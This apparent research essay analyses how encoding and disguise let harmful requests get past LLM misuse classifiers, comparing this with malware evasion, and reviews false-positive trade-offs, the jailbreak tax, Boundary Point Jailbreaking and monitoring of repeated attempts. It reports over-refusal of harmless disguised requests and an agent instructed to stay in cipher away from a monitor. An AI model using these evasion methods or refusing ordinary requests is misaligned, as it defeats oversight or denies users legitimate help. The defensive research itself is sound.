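None of these results are broken down by encoding, so any of the 21 vulnerabilities might have involved Base64, a metaphor or no disguise at all. The lower rates could mean that the newer systems are better at recognising encoded content, but the systems could also have improved only against other attacks.

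### Is a probe like watching a program run?

Neither a probe nor a sandbox needs its own decoder, because the target does the decoding. A small separate classifier may fall behind as the guarded model learns to read more encodings, but a probe works from the guarded model's own activations. The theorem by Ball and colleagues about fast filters doesn't directly apply to probes, since it concerns filters that receive only the prompt.

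The probe has one advantage over a sandbox. A sandbox runs a program in an artificial setting, which malware can detect or outwait. The probe monitors the real conversation for as long as the model is answering, much as antivirus software monitors a computer in use. But a sandbox contains the damage if the program is harmful, while a user keeps whatever part of an answer arrived before the probe flagged it.

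The comparison is weakest in how the evidence is interpreted. When a program in a sandbox deletes files or contacts a server, the operating system's records identify the action, but activations have no such labels. The probe has to learn from examples which combinations of numbers accompany harmful content, and it can only add those numbers up with fixed weights. A model might represent a harmful request in Base64 differently from the same request in English. If so, a probe trained mostly on English could miss the encoded version even though the model had decoded it, which is the same mismatched generalization the probe was supposed to avoid.

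The earlier experiment with invisible characters gives some reason for optimism, because a guard's internal values sometimes contained signs of harm that its verdict didn't reflect. But the invisible characters left the original words in place, so the experiment doesn't show that the same signs would appear after a model decodes a cipher.

The probe's training labels raise a similar concern. In their tests of different probe designs, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe to match the scores of a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4. If that classifier scored harmful text in some encoding as harmless because it could not understand it, the probe would have been trained to do the same. Labels from the original synthetic data worked about as well, so there is no sign of much damage overall, but failures on one rare encoding might not affect the average.

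Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its final answer. This is plausible, because an attacker would have to hide the request from the probe while leaving the model able to understand it. The bounty supports the claim only indirectly, since it tested the probe together with a separate classifier and a model trained to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a more direct test. Such a test would set a probe and a separate classifier to equal false-positive rates, give both the same harmful requests in plain and encoded form, and compare how many more each one missed after encoding.

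## Does training on encoded examples block legitimate text?

If a classifier misses encoded attacks, its developer can add some to the training data, label them as harmful and retrain it. This usually raises the catch rate on similar attacks, but there is disagreement about whether it also makes the classifier block harmless text in the same encoding. It will if the classifier has learned to flag the encoding itself instead of recognising harmful content.

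### The 2020 retraining experiment

Ceschin and colleagues tried training on evasive examples with their own malware detector, needforspeed, and the result was discouraging. They trained a second version on the same EMBER files as the first, plus the 594 evasive files from 2019 that they had earlier used as a test. They tested both versions on the 50 original samples from 2020 and on their own evasive versions of those samples. The harmless files in every test were the same Windows applications.

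| Training data | Malware in the test | FNR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER | Original samples | 0% | 0.1% |
| EMBER and the 594 evasive files | Original samples | 0% | 78.54% |
| EMBER | Team's evasive versions | 100% | 0.1% |
| EMBER and the 594 evasive files | Team's evasive versions | 0% | 78.54% |

The retrained version caught every evasive file that the first had missed, but it was useless in practice because it flagged 78.54% of harmless applications. The perfect catch rate is also less impressive than it looks, since a detector that flagged files at random at that rate would catch about 79% of malware.

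*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a similar result. Further training on attack pages cut successful attacks on two web-browsing agents to zero, but it raised false alarms from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other.

Ceschin and colleagues attribute their result to the resemblance between evasive malware and harmless software. Their own droppers, for example, had the Windows Calculator's imports. If a detector learns that files with such features are malware, it will also start to flag harmless programs that have them. The resemblance explains well why the first version missed the droppers. It explains the false alarms less directly, because the added files dated from 2019, before the team thought of copying the Calculator. But in 2019 attackers had padded files with strings from harmless programs, so the added files may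 have resembled harmless software in other ways.

The effect is surprisingly large, given that the 594 files made up less than 0.04% of the training data and the first version already detected about 528 of them, so only about 66 could have corrected a mistake. The threshold may have magnified a smaller change. With needforspeed's 80% threshold, a harmless program whose estimated probability of being harmless fell from 85% to 79% would have become a false alarm. Ceschin and colleagues don't report adjusting this threshold after retraining. A lower threshold would have let some harmless programs through again, probably along with some malware, and the error rates at that setting would be a fairer measure of the new files' effect.

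Another possible explanation is an inference that the team did not test. Contestants had wrapped and padded the malware in the 594 files, and the training data probably contained few harmless programs in similar wrappers, so the detector could have learned to treat the wrapper itself as a sign of malware, whatever was inside. Something similar had apparently already happened with packers.

This explanation is also incomplete, since the Windows applications presumably had no such wrapper. To flag them, the detector would have had to recognise wrappers by features that ordinary applications share, such as common imports, in which case both explanations are partly right. The team could have checked by putting harmless programs into the same droppers, adding them to the training data labelled as harmless, and seeing whether the false alarms went away.

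### Transforming harmless examples too

Some developers of misuse classifiers now do the equivalent with text. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and converts 100 of the harmful ones to Base64. Every Base64 request in the training data is now harmful, so the classifier can label them all correctly by flagging anything in Base64. If the developer also converts 100 harmless requests, that rule is wrong for half of the Base64 requests.

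More generally, let a be the share of harmful examples that have been through a transform, and b the share of harmless ones. Then

odds of harm, given the transform = (a / b) × overall odds of harm

When a and b are equal, the transform gives no information about the label.

This removes a misleading clue, but a small model that can't decode Base64 will still give harmful and harmless Base64 requests similar scores. Depending on the threshold, the classifier will flag nearly all of them or nearly none.

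*HaloGuard 1.0*, from July 2026, applies this method to a large set of synthetic training data. Its developers pair harmful requests with harmless ones that share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so the two differ mainly in what the user wants. They then apply the same transforms, including Base64, to both. Anthropic also kept each example's label when it varied the form of training examples for its constitutional classifiers, but HaloGuard's developers state the balance between the two labels as an explicit rule.

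The developers had learned from translation that they needed to balance harmful and harmless examples. In an early version, they translated only the harmful requests, and the classifier rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. The sentence is innocuous, so the classifier must have been reacting to the script. This is clearer evidence of a learned shortcut than the 2020 experiment, although the developers don't report how often it happened.

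Translating both sides helped only partly. For the smaller of HaloGuard's two models, the reported false-positive rate is 22.5% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, close to the 22.1% for English, but 68.5% for Indian languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% for Southeast Asian ones. The developers' discussion uses a much lower English rate, 4.3%, which matches their separate English benchmarks. Every language group does badly compared with that rate.

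The developers blame the result for Indian languages on thin coverage of those languages. A simple imbalance of labels can't explain it. Only 28.7% of the training examples in those languages were harmful, compared with 45.4% in English, so a classifier that went by language alone should have flagged a smaller share of requests in them. The larger model, with five times as many parameters, still wrongly flagged 60.7% of harmless requests in Indian languages. Treating the two labels equally therefore isn't enough if the classifier has too few good examples to learn from.

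The same could be true of encodings, but *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't report results for each encoding, and the released training data doesn't record which transform each example went through. The developers wanted the classifier to be familiar with common disguises, not to decode arbitrary ones. They also used a language model to check that training examples matched their labels, but it skipped batches with encoded text because, like the detectors in 2020, it couldn't decode them.

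HaloGuard's developers also describe weekly rounds of attacks by outsiders, who may use Base64 and other encodings. After each round, the developers retrain the classifier on the successful attacks. They don't mention adding harmless messages encoded the same way. If they add only the attacks, each round could recreate the imbalance they were trying to avoid.

### HiveTraceGuard-Pro's results in Russian

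*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (September 2026) provides the detailed error rates that HaloGuard lacks. Its developers trained a small classifier for Russian and English text on harmful and harmless examples, applying eight surface transforms to both. The transforms include random capitals, inserted symbols, Russian written in Latin letters, and text typed with the wrong keyboard layout.

People sometimes produce wrong-layout text by accident. Someone who forgets to switch from an English to a Russian keyboard layout when typing "привет" ("hello") gets "ghbdtn". An attacker can use the same substitution on purpose to disguise text.

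The developers tested requests in plain form and under eight transforms, five of which they had used in training. Across all eight transforms, the classifier wrongly flagged 13.9% of legitimate requests, compared with 1.6% in plain form. It also missed 12.3% of harmful requests, compared with 4.1% in plain form.

The rise in false positives is partly due to comparing different sets of requests. The 1.6% figure comes from 4,234 harmless requests, but the developers transformed only 450, which they had matched by subject with harmful ones. Those 450 were harder to classify even in plain form, with a false-positive rate of 5.3%. The transforms multiplied that rate by about 2.6, whereas comparing against the 1.6% figure gives a nearly ninefold increase.

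| Form of the request | Used in training | FPR | FNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, same requests | Yes | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All lower case | No | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | No | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Symbols inserted | Yes | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Symbols in place of letters | Yes | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 26.2% | 12.5% |
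| Informal rewriting | No | 10.7% | 30.7% |

Text typed in the wrong keyboard layout caused the most false alarms, even though the developers had included both harmful and harmless examples of it in the training data. Typing in capitals more than tripled the false positive rate. The classifier missed harmful requests most often when they were rewritten informally, which changes the wording instead of encoding it.

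In HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data, altered requests, which also include some artificial attacks, had 0.81 harmful examples for every harmless one, compared with 0.72 among all requests. By the formula above, a/b was about 1.1, so a request's altered form was only a weak sign of harm. For answers, a/b was about 2.4, but the developers didn't test altered answers. The imbalance for requests seems too small to explain an FPR of 26.2% on one transform, though the ratio for that transform alone could differ.

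The keyboard layout also suggests that a classifier can learn a transform narrowly. An earlier version of the classifier was trained on text that replaced five Russian letters with punctuation, while the test left those letters unchanged. It missed 67.5% of harmful requests in the test's version of the layout. The developers then made the training and test substitutions match and rebalanced the transformed examples, and the released version missed 12.5%. Because they changed more than the substitutions, the comparison doesn't establish how much the mismatch mattered. If it accounts for much of the difference, an attacker might defeat this kind of training with a small variation on a familiar encoding.

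The classifier flagged more harmless wrong-layout requests when it caught more harmful ones. Just before the last rebalancing, it missed 6.1% of the harmful requests and flagged 35.8% of the harmless ones. Afterwards, it missed 12.5% and flagged 26.2%.

The developers then tried to reduce both errors at once. They made six more rounds of changes to the data and one change to the training objective, but when one kind of error fell, the other repeatedly rose. The round aimed at false alarms cut the FPR for the wrong layout from 26.2% to 22.2%, but the FNR on disguised harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%. The developers decided not to release that version.

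These results don't test the remedy directly, because the developers don't compare their classifier with one trained on transformed harmful examples alone. HaloGuard's developers don't make this comparison for encodings either. Transforming examples with both labels may have prevented a much higher false positive rate, like the 78.54% in 2020, but the classifier was still less accurate on transformed text than on plain text.

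### Whether a larger model can avoid the trade-off

All of these versions had 0.6 billion parameters, so the developers couldn't tell whether the trade-off came from the data or from the model's size. Their tests of other guards suggest that size matters. The table compares theirs with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard, and two generations of Meta's Llama Guard. The figures for HiveTraceGuard-Pro differ slightly from those above because the developers used separate testing software here.

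| Guard | Parameters | Plain: FPR | Plain: FNR | Transformed: FPR | Transformed: FNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 2% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 4% | 9% | 4% | 18% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 3% | 10% | 3% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 2% | 43% | 8% | 38% |
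| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 7% | 38% | 24% | 16% |

Within the Qwen3Guard family, the largest model made fewer errors of both kinds on transformed text than the smallest. It also flagged far fewer harmless requests than HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 5% compared with 13%, while missing only slightly more harmful ones. So the trade-off that HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers repeatedly encountered isn't a fixed limit for all classifiers. The larger guard is slower, taking about 153 milliseconds per request compared with 14.

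A larger model isn't necessarily more accurate. Llama Guard 4 is the largest guard in the table and has the highest FPR on transformed text. Its FNR fell from 38% on plain requests to 16% on disguised ones, which would look like an improvement if false positives were ignored. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers also considered using a 32-billion-parameter model to label their training data, but rejected the idea after it wrongly flagged 82.7% of harmless wrong-layout requests in one test, compared with 25.3% for their own model.

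The comparison has other weaknesses. The guards ran at their published settings rather than at thresholds chosen to give equal FPRs. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers wrote the requests and used them while building their classifier, so the test may favour it. The plain requests also include many easy ones that the developers never transformed, as explained above.

Using any of these rates for Base64 would be a mistake, because neither training nor testing included it, although the guard's built-in instructions name a request hidden in Base64 as a kind of attack. Most of the transforms that were included leave much of the original text visible or replace letters one at a time. Base64 regroups the bits, so the same word can be encoded differently depending on its position in the message. This may be much harder for a small model to learn.

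### Tests that leave out harmless encoded text

Decoding a request before classifying it should avoid much of this problem, because the classifier can then judge ordinary text. *Reflex-Guard*, from August 2026, caught every harmful Base64 request in its test this way. But the harmless test prompts were 2,000 everyday chatbot requests from the AlpacaEval collection. *Reflex-Guard* reports no test on harmless prompts in Base64, so the rate of false alarms on them is unknown.

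There is some reason to expect a low false-positive rate (FPR). The developers report that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, far below the threshold of 0.25, so a decoded harmless message would pass easily if it scored about the same as its plain version. But that maximum conflicts with their main results, where 4.8% of the prompts that the same classifier flagged were harmless. On a test set with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, this implies an FPR of around 5%.

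Decoding could also cause false alarms. Reflex-Guard adds the word "DECODED" to the text it decodes, which might affect the score. Its published rule for recognising Base64 requires only four consecutive Base64 characters, so the word "test" qualifies. The actual software may be stricter. If it isn't, it will try to decode ordinary words and add meaningless characters to harmless requests.

A high catch rate on encoded attacks can be thoroughly misleading without a matching harmless test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, demonstrated this with models' own refusals. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, and replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. They also told the models that the text was encoded and asked them to work with it. The table gives the share of requests that each of four models, all with 7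 or 8 billion parameters, refused:

| Model | Plain harmful | Plain harmless | Disguised harmful | Disguised harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

On disguised text, Llama 3.1 refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, so its refusals were not evidence that it had recognised the harm. A test with only harmful requests would still rank it as the safest model. Qwen2.5 refused fewer harmful requests but was much better at distinguishing them from harmless ones. Neither result applies directly to separate classifiers or to Base64, which none of the four models could read.

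The instructions around an encoded request can matter as much as the encoding. Zhang, Xu and colleagues put plain text inside the same instructions and found that the instructions caused most of the loss on two models, while the altered letters caused most of it on a third. A fair test of a classifier should therefore include both plain and encoded requests inside the same instructions.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues included this control in their tests of separate guards. One guard blocked 25 of 100 harmful requests in one encoding, but it also blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text requests in the same wrapper. The 25 blocks are therefore not evidence that it understood the encoding.

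Harmless Base64 appears in practice, particularly in technical material. *SkillGate* (2026) describes a detector for malicious instruction files that people add to AI coding agents. The detector wrongly flagged an average of 17 out of 1,500 harmless files, an overall false-positive rate of only 1.13%, and about 13 of those flags came from Base64 in code examples and technical documentation. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,500 files contained Base64, so the false-positive rate among files that did could be far higher.

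### How an overall rate hides the problem

A low overall FPR can coexist with a high one on encoded text because most people don't send encoded text. If q is the share of harmless requests that are transformed, then

overall FPR = (1 − q) × plain FPR + q × transformed FPR

Suppose that q is 2%, and take the FPRs of 1.6% and 13.9% from HiveTraceGuard-Pro's tests:

0.98 × 0.016 + 0.02 × 0.139 = 0.0185

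The overall FPR is about 1.85%, only a quarter of a percentage point above the rate for plain text, but transformed requests are 2% of the harmless traffic and produce about 15% of the false alarms. This example uses the easier plain requests and the harder transformed ones. On matched requests, the transforms multiplied the FPR by 2.6. If they did the same to the general rate of 1.6%, the overall FPR would be about 1.65%.

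The same formula gives the cost of flagging every transformed request:

| Share of harmless requests that are transformed (q) | Overall FPR if the classifier flags 13.9% of them | Overall FPR if it flags all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.61% | 1.70% |
| 2% | 1.85% | 3.57% |
| 10% | 2.83% | 11.44% |

If only one harmless request in a thousand is encoded, an operator could block every encoded message and barely raise the overall share of harmless requests that are blocked. This might be reasonable for a general chatbot that refuses only on dangerous subjects, but it would be a poor choice for a programming assistant, whose users have more reason to paste encoded data.

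The formula also limits what an outsider can conclude from a company's overall figures. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. If harmless encoded messages made up 2% of that traffic, the system could have flagged at most 2.5% of them, because that would account for every flag. If they made up 0.1%, it could have flagged up to half of them.

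## What encoding costs the person who uses it

An encoded request that gets past a classifier is useful to an attacker only if the model then gives a good answer. Malware authors don't have this problem, because decoding restores every byte of the original program. A language model has to work out what an encoded question means as well as answer it, and it may do either badly. If encoding makes the answers much worse, it is less of a threat with chatbots than with malware, even where classifiers miss it.

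### The cost to the winning team

The organisers confirmed in their sandbox that the winning team's 50 samples still behaved like the originals. The team uploaded the samples before the scoring bug appeared, so the check was working at the time.

The main burden was labour. Ceschin and colleagues first tried to add imports to finished programs automatically, which broke every malware file, so they built the imports into the dropper instead. They could then reuse the same design for all 50 samples. The encoding itself only added a decoding step and, with Base64, made the hidden data a third larger.

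### Two attacks on Claude Opus 4

Cunningham and colleagues measured the equivalent drawback for a language model, which is lower accuracy. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on the plain questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems with four possible answers each. It scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that had worked against the older constitutional classifiers.

The losses are larger when measured against chance, since guessing would score 25%. Claude normally scores 49.2 points above that, but it kept only about 15% of this advantage under the more damaging attack and about half under the other.

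But these figures don't isolate the effect of encoding. Both attacks split the request into fragments and had the model disguise its answer, so the model had to reassemble the question, solve it and write in an unusual form. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test fragmentation and disguise separately, and any of these steps could have caused most of the errors. The results show that a complicated attack can cause errors, but not whether simply encoding a request in Base64 would.

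The gap between the two scores also matters because, if one working attack lowers accuracy much less than another, attackers can look for one that lowers it even less. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to find one.

### Whether the loss shrinks as models improve

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name. They define the tax as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

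where the jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model actually answered. To have answers they could check, they made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then used known jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the attack. It was about as high for the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as for those with 8 and 70 billion.

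This suggests that better models don't reduce the tax, but none of the eight attacks used a cipher; the closest was translation into another language. The largest losses came from attacks in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. Rewriting can remove or distort information, which a better model can't then recover. Encoding keeps all the information in the question, so a model that reads the encoding well enough should lose little.

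Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested this more directly in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them involving ciphers, to Claude models on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. The last column gives the average tax across all five sets. The paper reports this average for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, and the other averages are calculated from its accuracy figures.

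| Model | GPQA Diamond, plain | GPQA Diamond, jailbroken | Average tax on five tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

The performance lost to jailbreaking shrinks steadily as models improve. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on GPQA Diamond than Opus 4.5 did on the plain questions. Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss came from one test, on planning DNA-cloning experiments, where its score fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four tests, it lost an average of about 3.5%.

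The disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues may come partly from differences in the models tested. Their largest Llama scored 82.8% on a set of biology questions, about the same as the 82.2% scored by Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the newer study. So the earlier study may have tested only models about as capable as Haiku 4.5 or weaker.

Much of the weaker models' loss in accuracy seems to come from failing to decode the question. When Zhu and colleagues examined three models' answers, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Simple encodings, including Base64 and Morse code, barely reduced the stronger models' accuracy.

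Stronger models still lost more on problems that needed several steps of reasoning. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. Decoding may compete with reasoning for the model's capacity, but the researchers didn't test this, and five sets of questions are too few to establish the pattern.

The loss may also be larger when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task with tools. In a preliminary test of nine jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, the average tax was 40%. Without instructions to stay in cipher, the agent decoded its task once and then worked in plain text, where a monitor could have caught it. The researchers therefore told it to stay in cipher, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. ROT13, a simple letter shift, caused a loss of only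 1.7%, while some attacks that used no cipher caused very large losses, so the 40% average doesn't measure the effect of encoding alone.

These results cover only one family of models and harmless questions. The researchers reported the best score from ten ways of phrasing each request, so an attacker who didn't tune the phrasing would probably lose more performance.

### Disguises that are cheap but don't work

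A low tax is no use to an attacker if the classifier blocks the request. Zhu and colleagues also ran the jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology prompts on three of the models and scored the exchanges with Anthropic's deployed classifier:

| Attack | Exchanges not blocked | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Best prompt injection | 84% on two of the models | 10–14% |
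| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most others | Close to zero | Varied |

Base64 apparently reduces the model's accuracy very little but is nearly always blocked, since the paper names only complex ciphers as exceptions. The ciphers that did get through reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. This would be expected if roughly the same ciphers are difficult for the classifier and the guarded model, but the classifier could also be flagging familiar ciphers by their appearance. The researchers didn't include harmless encoded prompts, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The sample was also small, with 25 prompts, so each one changes the result by four percentage points.

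Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated search for text that misleads the classifier when placed before a question. It leaves the question unencoded, so the model can answer almost normally. An attacker able to run it has little reason to use a cipher. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release shouldn't count on jailbreaks making it less capable. That seems right for the attacks they tested, even though the most evasive ciphers still make the model less capable.

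### Hours and queries

Encoding a request takes seconds, but finding a disguise that works can take days. Attackers estimated that the four universal jailbreaks against the separate input and output classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find. The only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. This fits the exchange classifier's lower vulnerability rate per query, but 100 hours is one person's estimate of one success, and someone else might have been much faster or slower.

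These averages also leave out everyone who tried and failed. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on Anthropic's production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its discoverer 30 hours. The total, which includes the failed attempts, is more relevant to an attacker deciding whether to try.

The Paraná team reported the number of queries it used, 741, rather than hours. Anthropic's four systems each received between 198,000 and 695,000 queries. Those totals include queries from unsuccessful attackers, so a closer match is CUJO AI's count of 5,654 checks by the detectors over the whole competition. These counts aren't on the same scale, so they don't show that misuse classifiers are a hundred times harder to evade.

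Prior knowledge explains part of the gap in query counts. The Paraná team knew two of the detectors and tested against them privately. Its count leaves out those tests, which Quiring and colleagues give as the reason it is low. Anthropic's attackers had no copy of the classifiers, so all their failed attempts were counted. Competition entrants also saved queries because the rules used the count to break ties, whereas Anthropic stopped charging its later participants for queries.

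Grading also differed. A sandbox can compare a modified program's traces with the original's, but in the bounties a language model graded whether each answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. That cut-off is a judgement, and a stricter one would have produced fewer successes. Automatic grading also makes mistakes. In the February 2025 public test, Anthropic found that the grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and that a corrected run would have changed the outcome for 0.26%.

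Competition entrants could use a different trick for every file, but a universal jailbreak has to work across a whole set of questions. In the public test, two people got detailed answers to all eight questions with methods that Anthropic didn't consider universal. The Paraná team's dropper was close to universal in this sense, since one design carried all 50 samples, but the competition rules didn't require that.

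The time an attack takes is more informative when the same testers attack successive models. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models. The testers still broke every system. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in its resistance, and attributed the gains to work on safeguards.

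Resistance to attack still varies widely between companies. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measures the attacker's cost in dollars. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300 in July 2026, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

Human hours may soon be a poor measure of attackers' effort. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, from October 2026, describes an automated system at Anthropic that found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours. If attackers can run similar systems, the price of computation will matter more than how many hours a person is willing to spend. These trends measure the effort of breaking a safeguard by whatever method works best, since none of them isolates encoding.

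### Monitoring repeated attempts

Long searches give defenders another chance, because an attacker who fails many times leaves a record. PEberus used this by storing files it had flagged and comparing each new file with its nearest neighbour in the store. In general form, such a test flags a file x if

min d(x, s) ≤ δ, taken over all s in S

where S is the store, d measures how different two files are, and δ is the largest difference that still counts as a match. Attackers often change a file a little at a time. A padded version of flagged malware might fool the classification models but still be close enough to the earlier version to match.

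Quiring and colleagues had to keep false positives below 1%, so PEberus stored only the files it flagged. Storing every submission would have given it more to compare, including attempts it hadn't flagged, but harmless files also resemble one another. Two releases of the same application could look like an attacker's successive attempts, and PEberus would have flagged the newer one.

Because of this choice, a file that evades detection never enters the store, so an attacker can make further versions of it without matching anything there. Files that the attacker tests at home don't enter it either.

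The winning droppers should have been a good target for this defence, since they shared most of their outer program. PEberus had flagged 29 of them before the team encoded the malware inside, yet all the encoded versions got through. The published accounts don't explain why the similarity test failed, but Ceschin and colleagues' measurements suggest a possible reason. Using a standard file-comparison tool, they found that putting malware into droppers increased the number of similar pairs of files but reduced the number of very similar pairs. A strict δ, which keeps false positives down, would miss many of the weaker matches. Ceschin and colleagues still suggested using similarity checks to connect an evasive dropper with one that a detector had already caught.

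Anthropic's proposal to investigate users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers would monitor people instead of files. The company described this as something it could do and gave no results. Monitoring users has a clear advantage against encoding because it can link attempts made from the same account. A simple comparison of texts could miss the same request written in two ciphers, since the two versions may share no words.

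An attacker can open more accounts or spread the work among several people, though. Innocent users can also trigger a classifier repeatedly. If a service flags 0.05% of harmless messages, the rate at which Anthropic's final system flagged real traffic, someone who sends 2,000 of them should expect one flag. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of a chemist's questions, the chemist should expect ten flags in 200 questions. When Cunningham and colleagues counted queries from attackers, they included anyone who had more than 5% of their queries refused. That rule is sensible for people who have signed up to attack a system, but in ordinary traffic it could include the chemist too.

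Monitoring also has to catch the search before it succeeds. Boundary Point Jailbreaking tries many pieces of text, and early ones tend to score as harmful, so the search should attract attention. Once it has finished, the attacker can use the results on new questions with few further flags. Ceschin and colleagues similarly argued that about five attempts per malware sample might be too few for a typical intrusion-detection system to notice. Their team needed nearly 15 queries per sample, but a busy service could easily overlook that many too.
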